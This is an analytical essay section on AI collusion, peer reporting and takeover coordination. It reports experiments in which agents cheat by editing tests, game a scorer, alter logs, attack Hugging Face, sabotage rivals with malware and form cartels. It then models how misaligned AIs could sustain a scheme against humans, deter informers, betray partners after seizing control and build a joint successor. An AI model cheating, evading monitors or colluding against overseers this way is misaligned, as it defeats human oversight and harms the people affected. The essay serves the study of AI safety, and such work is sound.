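### When a teammate admits to cheating

Another kind of experiment makes the defection obvious and records who reports it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 AI agents into 420 teams, 60 for each of seven models. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth member that the researchers controlled.

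Every agent received its own short programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by changing the contradictory test or by writing code that gave the wrong answer it required. To add pressure, the instructions said that the agent had already failed three times. They also said to work alone and not to discuss the task.

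Once all three agents had run their tests, the fourth member did one of three things, assigned at random. It posted that it had cheated and that everyone did so, posted that it had left the faulty test failing and had explained this in its report, or stayed silent. The agents received a notice when a message was waiting but had to open the team chat to read it. Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor would review the chat.

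When a teammate admitted cheating, 29.0 per cent of agents mentioned it in their final report to the user if nobody had told them about an auditor, and 31.0 per cent did if they expected one. The difference was not statistically significant.

The choice of model affected reporting far more than the presence of an auditor. Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the teammate in 90.0 per cent of cases without an auditor and 96.7 per cent with one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents did so in 86.7 per cent either way. The rates for the other models ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Overall, about 108 of the 120 Claude agents reported the cheating, compared with about 18 of the 300 others.

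The average is low partly because some agents never found out what their teammate had done. The next table shows how often each model cheated, depending on what its teammate did, and how often agents read a message when there was one.

| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate | Read the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
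| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 85% |

No GPT-5.6 Sol agent read the message, because these agents submitted their work as soon as their tests passed. Reading it would have taken one of their 20 turns. They also had no need to read it, since nothing in their task depended on what the teammate had done. This is a simpler reason than the one in the theory of costly observation, which predicts that players will not look at a partner they expect to cooperate.

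Excluding them, about 38 per cent of the agents that read the admission reported it. Some of the others followed the teammate's example. DeepSeek agents cheated in 98 per cent of cases after the admission, compared with 78 per cent when the teammate was silent. Across all models, 13.7 per cent of the cheating agents in teams where a member made the admission described cheating as normal practice, often as the team's norm, compared with 3.4 per cent in teams with a silent member.

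Agents rarely confronted a teammate that admitted cheating. Agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything after the admission. Two Claude Opus agents urged the teammate to tell its user what it had done, and one DeepSeek agent said that it had cheated too.

The experiment is good evidence that models differ widely in whether they report a peer. It assigned teammates at random, and a human coder who did not know the model or condition agreed with 94 per cent of the reporting codes. It is much weaker evidence about retaliation, because the teammate's cheating deceived its user but took nothing from the other agents, and they had no way to punish the teammate. The admission also meant that the agents did not have to detect the cheating, which is the main difficulty of monitoring.

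### Reading collusion from inside a model

Because a partner that conceals a defection will not admit it in a chat, researchers have looked for signs of it inside the models. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. Activations are the large sets of numbers that a language model produces as it processes text.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which they had told some members to collude secretly. They scored each agent, combined the group's scores and tested the method on other tasks. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of collusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

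In one test, colluders in a card game passed information through public signals that looked innocent. The best method of combining probe scores reached at least 0.99 on each of four models. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding from non-colluding play unless they first saw examples of the kind of signal involved. When given examples from the probes' training data instead, a Claude Sonnet model caught 11 of 20 cases.

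No single way of combining the scores worked best everywhere, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's activations show it, and neither is known in advance. The probes were also less successful when agents had begun to collude without being told to. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases of collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman argue that results like these overstate what probes can detect. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting only the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. In their simulations, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted.

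The probe published by Rose and colleagues did not separate the refusers from the colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A rebuilt version of another detector, AcMAS, flagged 85 per cent of refusers and 88 per cent of colluders. A new probe trained on examples that included refusers reached 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

They also found that the timing of a test can inflate its result. A rule based only on agents' votes scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the discussion before the vote helped little, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder had argued publicly for the group's secret choice. Even a monitor given every agent's public position caught only 5 per cent of attempts when allowed one false alarm in a hundred.

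Activations seem to contain some information about an agent's decision to collude. When agents with identical instructions could choose whether to collude, a probe distinguished those who joined from those who refused with an AUROC of 0.73, even without the instruction. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 45 per cent of attempts. If one group in a hundred were colluding, fewer than a third of the probe's alarms would be correct.

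In another test, the model acquired the collusive goal through training, with no mention of it in any prompt, and probes identified the colluders almost perfectly. The probes may have been partly detecting other traces of the training.

This bears on defection within a group, because members would need to know whether a partner had really joined or was only pretending. If the scores of joiners and refusers are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.73 means that the best cutoff is wrong about a third of the time. Cooperation failed in the worked example of a belief-free equilibrium when players misread each other a quarter of the time, so partners would have to combine many readings this accurate. They would also need access to one another's activations, which agents that only exchange messages do not have.

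Colluders may also change their behaviour if they know about the probe. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment in which Das and colleagues (2026) warned the colluders about it. The probe still ranked agents almost as well as before, but it detected fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

### Trust among the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a computer security benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents given one looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI had not authorised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack.

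These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Because the transcripts were very long, they used other AI agents for much of the analysis. They warn that those agents often made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

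The agents on the board wanted to make an automated scorer accept their work. A general method would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so each could have waited for others to find one. Wijk and colleagues looked for such free riding and did not notice any. Most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades, such as an offer to run a process for another agent if it did the same, made up a very small part of the traffic. The incident therefore offers no evidence of how the agents would have punished a free rider.

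Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks in order to collect information for the group. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left. An agent that is about to stop has no future cooperation to lose, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain why it would help. Many volunteers also believed their own score was already lost, so helping put little at risk. At least one agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed, after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

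One agent promised to run a damaging test on its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent noticed and pressed it to honour the commitment, arguing that the volunteer had nothing left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reproduced message threatened no penalty. In its reasoning, the volunteer weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the group, and decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues do not confirm that it ran the test.

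The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared its own version, then removed it minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. Many other experiments of this kind sent nothing back, so an agent waiting for the result could not easily have told whether this one had failed or its owner had withdrawn it.

The agents often checked one another's technical claims. When one suggested a way to work out the correct answers to the tasks, another tested it on its own task and told the group that it worked. A leading coordinator asked two others to audit its early results, and several agents repeated one another's experiments before building on them. When an agent predicted a wave of computer resets that did not come, others quickly pointed out the mistake. Some agents set off alerts by accident and apologised. An agent could easily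 verify all these claims by running the same test or waiting for the predicted event, but it is harder to check whether a partner has done its best.

Conflicts arose over shared files and equipment. Agents could post a "hold", asking others to leave something alone, or a "veto" against a proposed action. In one team, a file disappeared and the agent in charge of the file did not respond. A teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and then replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate.

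Other cases went worse. One agent gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, suspected recklessness or malice, and decided to restore its version and post a veto. A third saw that many agents were ignoring a hold but kept to it. In these examples the agents tried to repair the damage or kept cooperating, and Wijk and colleagues describe no lasting punishment.

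An unsigned message did not prove who had sent it. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began to add digital signatures to important messages so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages, less than 1 per cent of the messages on the board. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature also shows only who made a claim, not whether it is true.

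Agents altered some records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were small tests meant to help deceive the scorer, not fellow agents. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes. If agents can alter such records, their partners cannot safely treat the records as proof of past conduct.

Agents could also have turned against the group by alerting humans. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered this, and none that did it. Some said reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it.

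The incident is weak evidence about how partners with different goals behave. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and were trying to get the same thing from the scorer. A discovery was usually just as useful to its finder after others learned of it, so the agents had little incentive to defect.

Training may also have made the agents unusually willing to help. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. If so, the agents helped one another largely out of a habit of following other agents' requests, and they might not help a partner whose goals they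 opposed.

### Agents with conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how agents behaved when their instructions conflicted. According to the company's account, as quoted in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, three copies of the same Claude model in each trial had to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed, and the researchers watched for four hours to see how they would respond to one another.

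The agents noticed that something was undoing their work. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news article about the study, reports that they assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They then escalated, for example by disabling rivals' accounts. Anderson adds that some later sabotaged the others with increasingly aggressive malware.

The agents had detected real interference but misjudged the reason for it, since the others were only following their own instructions. The Claude agents had more reason to respond than the human subjects who overlooked a partner's first defection, because the interference continued and would have kept them from completing their task. But their response shows that accurate monitoring can still lead to conflict when agents misread one another's intentions.

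The comparison with the Hugging Face incident suggests that running on the same model is not enough to make agents cooperate. Copies of one model helped each other, even to their own disadvantage, when they shared an objective, while copies of another worked against each other when their instructions conflicted. The two cases also differ in many other ways, including the models, their training and whether the agents had a place to talk, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

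The Anthropic experiment also does not test whether agents with different goals could sustain cooperation for mutual gain. The program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three agents had to fail unless they negotiated a compromise that their instructions did not mention. The agents had no agreement to enforce and no promised future benefit that a partner could withdraw.

Training can also change how a model treats its rivals. Anderson describes a simulated business competition, Vending Bench Arena, in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it omitted that training for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

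## Could AIs with different goals see a partner betray a joint scheme against humans?

Experiments and incidents so far do not show whether AI agents with opposed goals could sustain a joint scheme, so writers on AI risk have had to argue from theory and analogy, and they reach very different conclusions.

### The dispute over AI alliances

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can make collusion among AI systems fragile, even if the systems are far more capable than any human. He considers systems that answer questions, with some proposing solutions and others looking for faults in them. In his account, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, observe one another's actions and meet repeatedly. It is hardest among many systems with different training, information and roles, especially if they can exchange only limited messages and one honest member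 is enough to expose the rest. Developers would often use such a varied group anyway, because different critics catch different mistakes.

Critics pointed out that copies of one model may have no reason to defect against each other, that language models learn from much of the same text, and that developers can hardly restrict communication among systems deployed on the internet. Drexler answered that designers can count copies as one source of information and assign the checking to different systems. Moreover, he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of failed arrangements do not refute him.

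Another critic doubted that larger numbers make collusion harder. The critic argued that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a plotter in a large circle can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. This is compatible with Drexler's view, because a coup needs only part of the circle, while Drexler wants arrangements in which collusion fails unless everyone takes part.

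Thane Ruthenis takes the opposite view in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*. Ruthenis mainly argues that AIs would communicate with one another faster and in more detail than with humans. Every exchange gives its participants another chance to protect their interests, and humans would miss most of the exchanges. Ruthenis compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other but talk with each other far more often than with the tribe. Each soon learns what the tribe has offered its rival, and they settle on a bargain at the tribe's expense.

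One critic objected that real colonial powers fought each other constantly, with local peoples on both sides. Ruthenis asked how often those peoples ended up better off. The critic answered that outcomes varied widely. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, for example, and the choice of ally seems to have mattered.

Better communication would help AIs agree on terms, but it would do less to help them notice a breach, since a partner will claim to have kept the agreement whether or not it did.

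Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn against building superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also expect capable AIs to collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths divided into factions. The children can reward informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI monitor must be clever enough to understand the tricks of the systems it watches, but not so clever that it becomes a threat too.

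Yudkowsky also replied to Drexler directly, writing that if twenty systems much smarter than humans could all gain by cooperating, humans should not expect to arrange matters so that they defect. He thinks such systems could model one another's reasoning and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts they would be capable enough to protect anyone from stronger ones. Drexler believes they could, for instance by helping people build defences in advance. They therefore disagree largely about how capable AI systems must be before they can predict one another reliably, and how much humans could achieve with systems below that level.

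Others in these discussions disagreed about whether the AIs' goals would let them cooperate. One argued that AIs with unrelated long-term goals each want control of the same resources, so any alliance would last only until one member could overpower the rest. Another answered that both members would still prefer a coin toss for control to being shut down by humans. Both arguments can be right, in which case the AIs would have good reason to ally and equally good reason to expect betrayal later.

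*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) expects something between these extremes, with AIs restraining one another less reliably than the branches of a constitutional government do, but not acting as a single power. It says it is unclear which extreme is closer to the truth.

How much the members' goals would differ is also uncertain. If the AIs are instances of a few models that share a goal, they have little to gain by cheating one another. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, many misaligned AIs would probably either care about themselves or be unsure what they would value after reflection, which would make them less sure that other AIs share their goals. A reader objected that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect other misaligned AIs to reach the same ones.

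### Five ways to betray a joint scheme

Some ways of cheating on a joint scheme would be much easier for the other members to notice than others. The table lists five ways to cheat. A "successor" here is a later AI system that the members help design or train.

| Defection | What the others may notice | How late | Does it identify the culprit? | Can they still punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing less work than agreed | Poor joint results, which bad luck could also explain | Soon for short tasks, much later for long ones | Only if they can check each member's work separately | Yes, by withholding help |
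| Keeping money, computing power or information | Accounts that do not balance, if anyone keeps accounts | When they next compare accounts | Only if the accounts show each member's holdings | Yes, unless the culprit can now manage alone |
| Informing humans | A shutdown or an investigation, or nothing while humans watch and wait | Anything from minutes to never | Rarely, because humans may have found the scheme themselves | Usually not, because the others may no longer be running |
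| Shaping a successor toward its own goals | Unexpected choices by the successor where the members' goals conflict | Often only once the successor is in use | Rarely, because mistakes in training can look the same | Only before the successor takes control |
| Seizing control once the scheme has succeeded | The seizure itself | At once, but too late | Yes | No |

Low effort and hoarding resemble the problems that repeated-game theory studies. They recur, each instance gains the culprit a limited amount, and the other members can respond by cooperating less. If the members saw separate signals about each member's work, they could deter much of this cheating with less lost cooperation than if they saw only a joint result.

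The theory fits less well when the betrayal consists of informing humans or shaping a successor, because a single act may settle the outcome. A partner that discovers the act afterwards may be unable to respond, however accurate its evidence.

Members would also have few ways to punish a cheat. They could not take it to court, and reporting it to humans would probably expose their own part in the scheme. They could only withhold help or exclude the cheat from the gains, and an excluded member would have less reason to keep the scheme secret.

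### Betrayal after success

Suppose two AIs have taken control and agreed to share it equally. Full control is worth 100 to either AI, and half is worth 50. One can attack the other by surprise, which gives it everything with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Attacking is worth 70 on average, compared with 50 for keeping the agreement.

The attacker's patience, measured by its discount factor, does not affect this comparison, because a successful attack leaves the victim no later round in which to retaliate. More accurate monitoring of past conduct would not help either, because the victim learns at once what happened and who did it, and only a warning before the attack could protect it.

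The attack could still be a bad choice for other reasons. If fighting destroyed 40 per cent of what the winner gained, attacking would be worth only 0.7 × 60 = 42. An AI might also value the second half of the prize less than the first. If half were worth 80 to it and the whole 100, it would not risk the 80 it already had for a 70 per cent chance of 100. And if neither AI could disable the other, they would still be in a repeated game after their success and would still need to monitor each other.

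An AI may still have reason to join a scheme in which it expects its partner to betray it. Suppose the scheme has a 50 per cent chance of success and members get nothing if it fails. A member that trusts its partner expects to get 50 from success, so it values the scheme at 0.5 × 50 = 25. A member that expects its partner to attack after success has a 30 per cent chance of surviving with everything, worth 100, so it values the scheme at 0.5 × 30 = 15. If its alternative is being shut down, which is worth 0, it should still join. But humans could win it over with any offer worth more than 15, whereas a member that trusted its partner would need more than 25.

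Cooperation would be harder to sustain if the members knew when the scheme would succeed. As in a repeated game with a known last round, they would expect betrayal at the end, which would give them less reason to cooperate earlier. The threat to withhold future help would deter betrayal more if the date were uncertain.

If AIs are helping humans build an aligned superintelligence, the misaligned ones will never have another chance to take control once it exists. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect them to look hardest for ways to collude just before that point. This deadline would give them more reason to act together against humans, but it would also bring closer the moment when they could gain by attacking one another.

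### The risk of discovery

δ includes the chance of a next round, so an AI in the scheme that humans may discover, retrain or replace has a lower δ than its patience alone would give it. It therefore has less to lose by cheating its partners.

Each additional member increases this risk. Suppose an AI would give the next round a weight of δ = 0.99 if nothing threatened the scheme, and each of 20 members has an independent 1 per cent chance per round of informing humans. The chance that nobody informs in a given round is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, so δ falls to about 0.81. With the standard payoffs, the longest detection lag that still deters defection then drops from 68 rounds to 3. With three members, δ would be about 0.96 and the longest lag would be 17 rounds.

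Being replaced matters less to an AI whose goals concern the world rather than its own survival. If its partners can still help or hinder those goals after it is gone, it has a reason to keep their goodwill. That reason holds only if the partners remember what it did and someone who shares its goals remains to benefit.

### What would help AIs watch one another

AI agents have some advantages over human conspirators, since much of what they do leaves records on computers. A log that every member of a scheme could read would turn private signals into a shared history. For agents that work across organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mechanisms that record an agent's past conduct and show it to those it deals with. It notes that these mechanisms depend on lasting identities, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new one. A joint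 scheme would also need lasting identities, because its members could not exclude a cheat they failed to recognise.

Reacting quickly would help AIs deal with defections that are visible immediately. An AI can respond to these within seconds, while the risk that humans discover the scheme may build up over days. Speed helps much less when the evidence is slow to appear, as when a successor's real goals show only in an unusual situation.

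An AI that knows how it would respond to an offer has some idea how a copy of itself would respond to the same offer. This self-knowledge is least useful for predicting partners with different goals, when prediction is most needed, because those partners have usually had different training or instructions.

AIs would also have to keep checking. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a game in which four agents try to escape a room. Each agent knows one part of a four-part password. For the other parts, it can see which agents endorse an answer, but not the answer itself. An agent can pay a coin to check a part for itself. Submitting the right password frees every survivor, while submitting a wrong one kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

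Three of the agents ran on the same model. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could control when it made mistakes. The others never saw these mistakes directly and had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or a teammate's death. The next table compares agents that remembered earlier games with agents that did not.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, always reliable partner | Share of checks aimed at partner, no memory | Same share after partner failed once |
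|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models checked far less once their partner had proved reliable. After a failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed many more of their checks at the partner that had failed. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team, including members that had made no mistake.

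The pattern of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the culprit, compared with 24 per cent when the two failures were far apart.

Constant checking was a poor policy in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reduced its checks, had the lowest score in every scenario where the partner failed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from indecision. But a partner with opposed goals might behave well until the stakes were high, and by then a model that had learned to trust it would be checking least.

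The experiment is fairly good evidence that these models adjust their checks to a partner's record, although Chen ran each condition with memory just five or ten times per model. It is weak evidence about betrayal, because the scripted partner gained nothing from its mistakes and the whole team shared the goal of escaping.

### What would hinder them

A log is useful only if members cannot rewrite their own entries, and agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some records of their actions. Even an accurate log records only what a partner has done so far. The others might test the partner beforehand to predict what it will do at a decisive moment.

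*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests may fail. If one AI can observe how another responds to a set of test situations but cannot see inside it, the second AI can behave differently in every other situation without being detected. Testing deters the second AI only if it cannot tell a test from the real occasion. Developers face the same problem when a model recognises that they are evaluating it.

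A partner's treatment of humans would also be a poor guide to how it would treat other AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could take humans' property without seeming a thief to other AIs, much as people do not consider a farmer a thief for collecting a hen's eggs. If so, AIs would not necessarily distrust a partner for deceiving humans, but they also could not take its siding with them against humans as evidence that it would keep its promises to them.

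Human oversight can interfere with the AIs' monitoring of each other. Humans who read the AIs' messages may discover the scheme, and limits on messages make it harder for members to compare what they have seen. Limits on memory are a bigger obstacle. A reply to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes AI services that handle one request and then lose all record of it. Such a system does not know who sent the request or what happened in the previous one, so it could not recognise or punish a partner that had cheated it. The reply does not claim that this makes collusion impossible, and its argument does not apply to agents that keep notes or work for days on one task.

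In the example above, a reward worth 20 for informing would attract a member that expected betrayal but not one that trusted its partner. The more a member suspects that others will take the reward, the less the scheme is worth to it, so suspicion alone could lead it to inform first.

Humans would have to be able to reward informers, and the AIs would have to believe that they would. The children's treasure chest stops working once the sociopaths can take it. Humans would also need a way to verify reports. If they rewarded accusations without checking them, an AI could profit by inventing a scheme, just as a player compensated for every bad report gains by making one up. Informers would be most useful while humans still controlled the systems and could check the evidence.

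Current models differ greatly in how willing they are to report other agents. Claude agents usually reported a teammate that admitted cheating, but none of the agents in the Hugging Face incident is known to have alerted humans to the attack. An AI in a mixed group would therefore need to know which models its partners ran on and how training had changed those models.

### Reading a partner's code

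If an AI could see in advance how its partner would act, it would not need to wait for signals about what the partner had done. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) modeled this possibility with a game in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

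The simplest example, which Duclaux and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. With the standard payoffs, two CliqueBots get 1 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0. Cooperation therefore holds in a single round, without patience, punishment or signals about past actions. In principle, reading each other's code could even prevent betrayal after a joint scheme succeeds, which repeated play cannot.

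CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment in its code, which has no effect on what the program does, is enough to make an otherwise identical partner defect.

DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No partner can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has already found one. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The statement that two DupocBots will cooperate with each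 other is of this kind.

Small differences between programs can still have unexpected effects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that some programs cooperate with each other when one might expect them to defect, and others defect when one might expect them to cooperate. They left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, in their own proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates whatever the limit on proof length, and they checked this result by computer.

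According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing opponents' code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the leading programs ignored it. Language models seem to be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that read and adapted to an opponent's code. Populations of models with cooperative, deceptive and self-interested aims also reached approximate program equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such experiments have produced deception as well as cooperation.

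An AI would often know only part of what it needed to know about a partner. Duclaux and colleagues model this with programs that receive a probability for each program the partner might be. They measure transparency from 0, where a program gets no information about its partner, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces. They also vary how confident a program must be that its partner is suitable before cooperating.

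In simulations with eight programs, full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the information concerned behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 to cooperate fully, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds depend on the chosen programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

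Duclaux and colleagues also prove a limit similar to the monitoring results. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its partner, the only possible outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Reading code therefore helps only to the extent that a treacherous program looks different from an honest one.

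Each AI would have to verify three things:

- **The code is the code that acts.** *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that commitments through code run into trouble when a partner cannot inspect all of it, or when its owner can change it after the inspection.
- **The code will lead to cooperation when it matters.** A large neural network consists of billions of numbers and contains no readable rule such as "cooperate if the partner does". Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before their results apply to such systems.
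- **Nothing else will act for the partner.** An AI could keep its promise while another copy or a different program broke it.

A rough calculation shows how accurate the inspection must be. Suppose two AIs meet once with the standard payoffs, and each cooperates only if it judges the other to be a conditional cooperator like itself. Each judgment is right with probability π, and the errors are independent. An honest AI gains 2π on average from its partner's cooperation and gives up π by cooperating itself, for a net gain of π. A treacherous AI gains 2(1 − π) and gives up nothing. Treachery is therefore the better choice unless π is at least 2/3. If a partner's cooperation were worth 1.1 instead of 2, this threshold would rise to about 92 per cent.

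The probe that distinguished willing colluders from agents that refused would be wrong about a third of the time, so it would barely pass the easier test. Even that would require partners to have access to one another's internals and not learn to deceive the probe. Future AIs might do much better. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs may inspect one another's minds directly, or redesign themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy.

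With this kind of inspection, an AI would have to understand its partner's code rather than observe its conduct. Reliable inspection would help because it comes before the partner can do damage. But partners that could change their code would have to inspect each other repeatedly, and would again have to worry about what happened between inspections.

Better inspection would help partly aligned AIs as well as misaligned ones. One participant in the discussion of Drexler's argument suggested that AIs able to prove facts about their goals could find the partners whose goals were closest to their own, so even a few partly aligned systems could form the core of an alliance that protected humans. A critic replied that such an alliance might still take control from humans, even if they liked the resulting future somewhat better.

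### Building a successor together

AIs could also create a new system to act for all of them. Ruthenis describes AIs handing all their resources to a successor whose goals are a weighted combination of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise suggest that AIs could jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that each trusts to represent its interests. Once the original AIs had given up their power, none could betray the others.

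One advantage of a joint successor is that all the members can examine it, whereas each has only its own signals about its partners' conduct. If their inspections usually agree, they can decide together whether to accept the successor or start again.

To trust it, each member would have to verify that:

- the design expresses its own goals correctly;
- the successor gives the agreed weight to everyone's goals, including in situations that nobody has tested;
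- no member has added something that favours itself;
- the others have handed over all their resources and kept no copies that could act against the successor.

The members would first have to work out how to specify goals and confirm that an AI has them, which humans have not yet done. Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to manage this. Cryptography might help members prove particular claims without revealing everything about themselves, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* warns that cryptographic commitments introduce security risks.

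Timing is a further difficulty, because Ruthenis does not expect AIs to be able to build the successor while humans can still stop them. They would have to build it after the scheme had succeeded, and every member would have an opportunity to seize control before the handover. Ruthenis concedes that members might also try to sabotage the successor in their own favour, unless their shared way of reasoning already made them cooperate. But humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to do at least as well.

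The AIs could avoid that dangerous interval by building the successor earlier, but they would then have to complete a long technical project that humans might discover. They would also be less able to inspect an AI's goals at that stage.

A joint successor could therefore remove the need for monitoring after the handover, but the AIs would then depend entirely on one inspection of the successor. If they missed a flaw in it, they could lose everything, rather than the single round's payoff they might lose by missing a flaw in an ordinary partner's conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to be unable to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. A weaker AI would be in much the same position with a stronger partner, so a joint successor is most plausible among AIs that are about equally good at designing and inspecting such systems.
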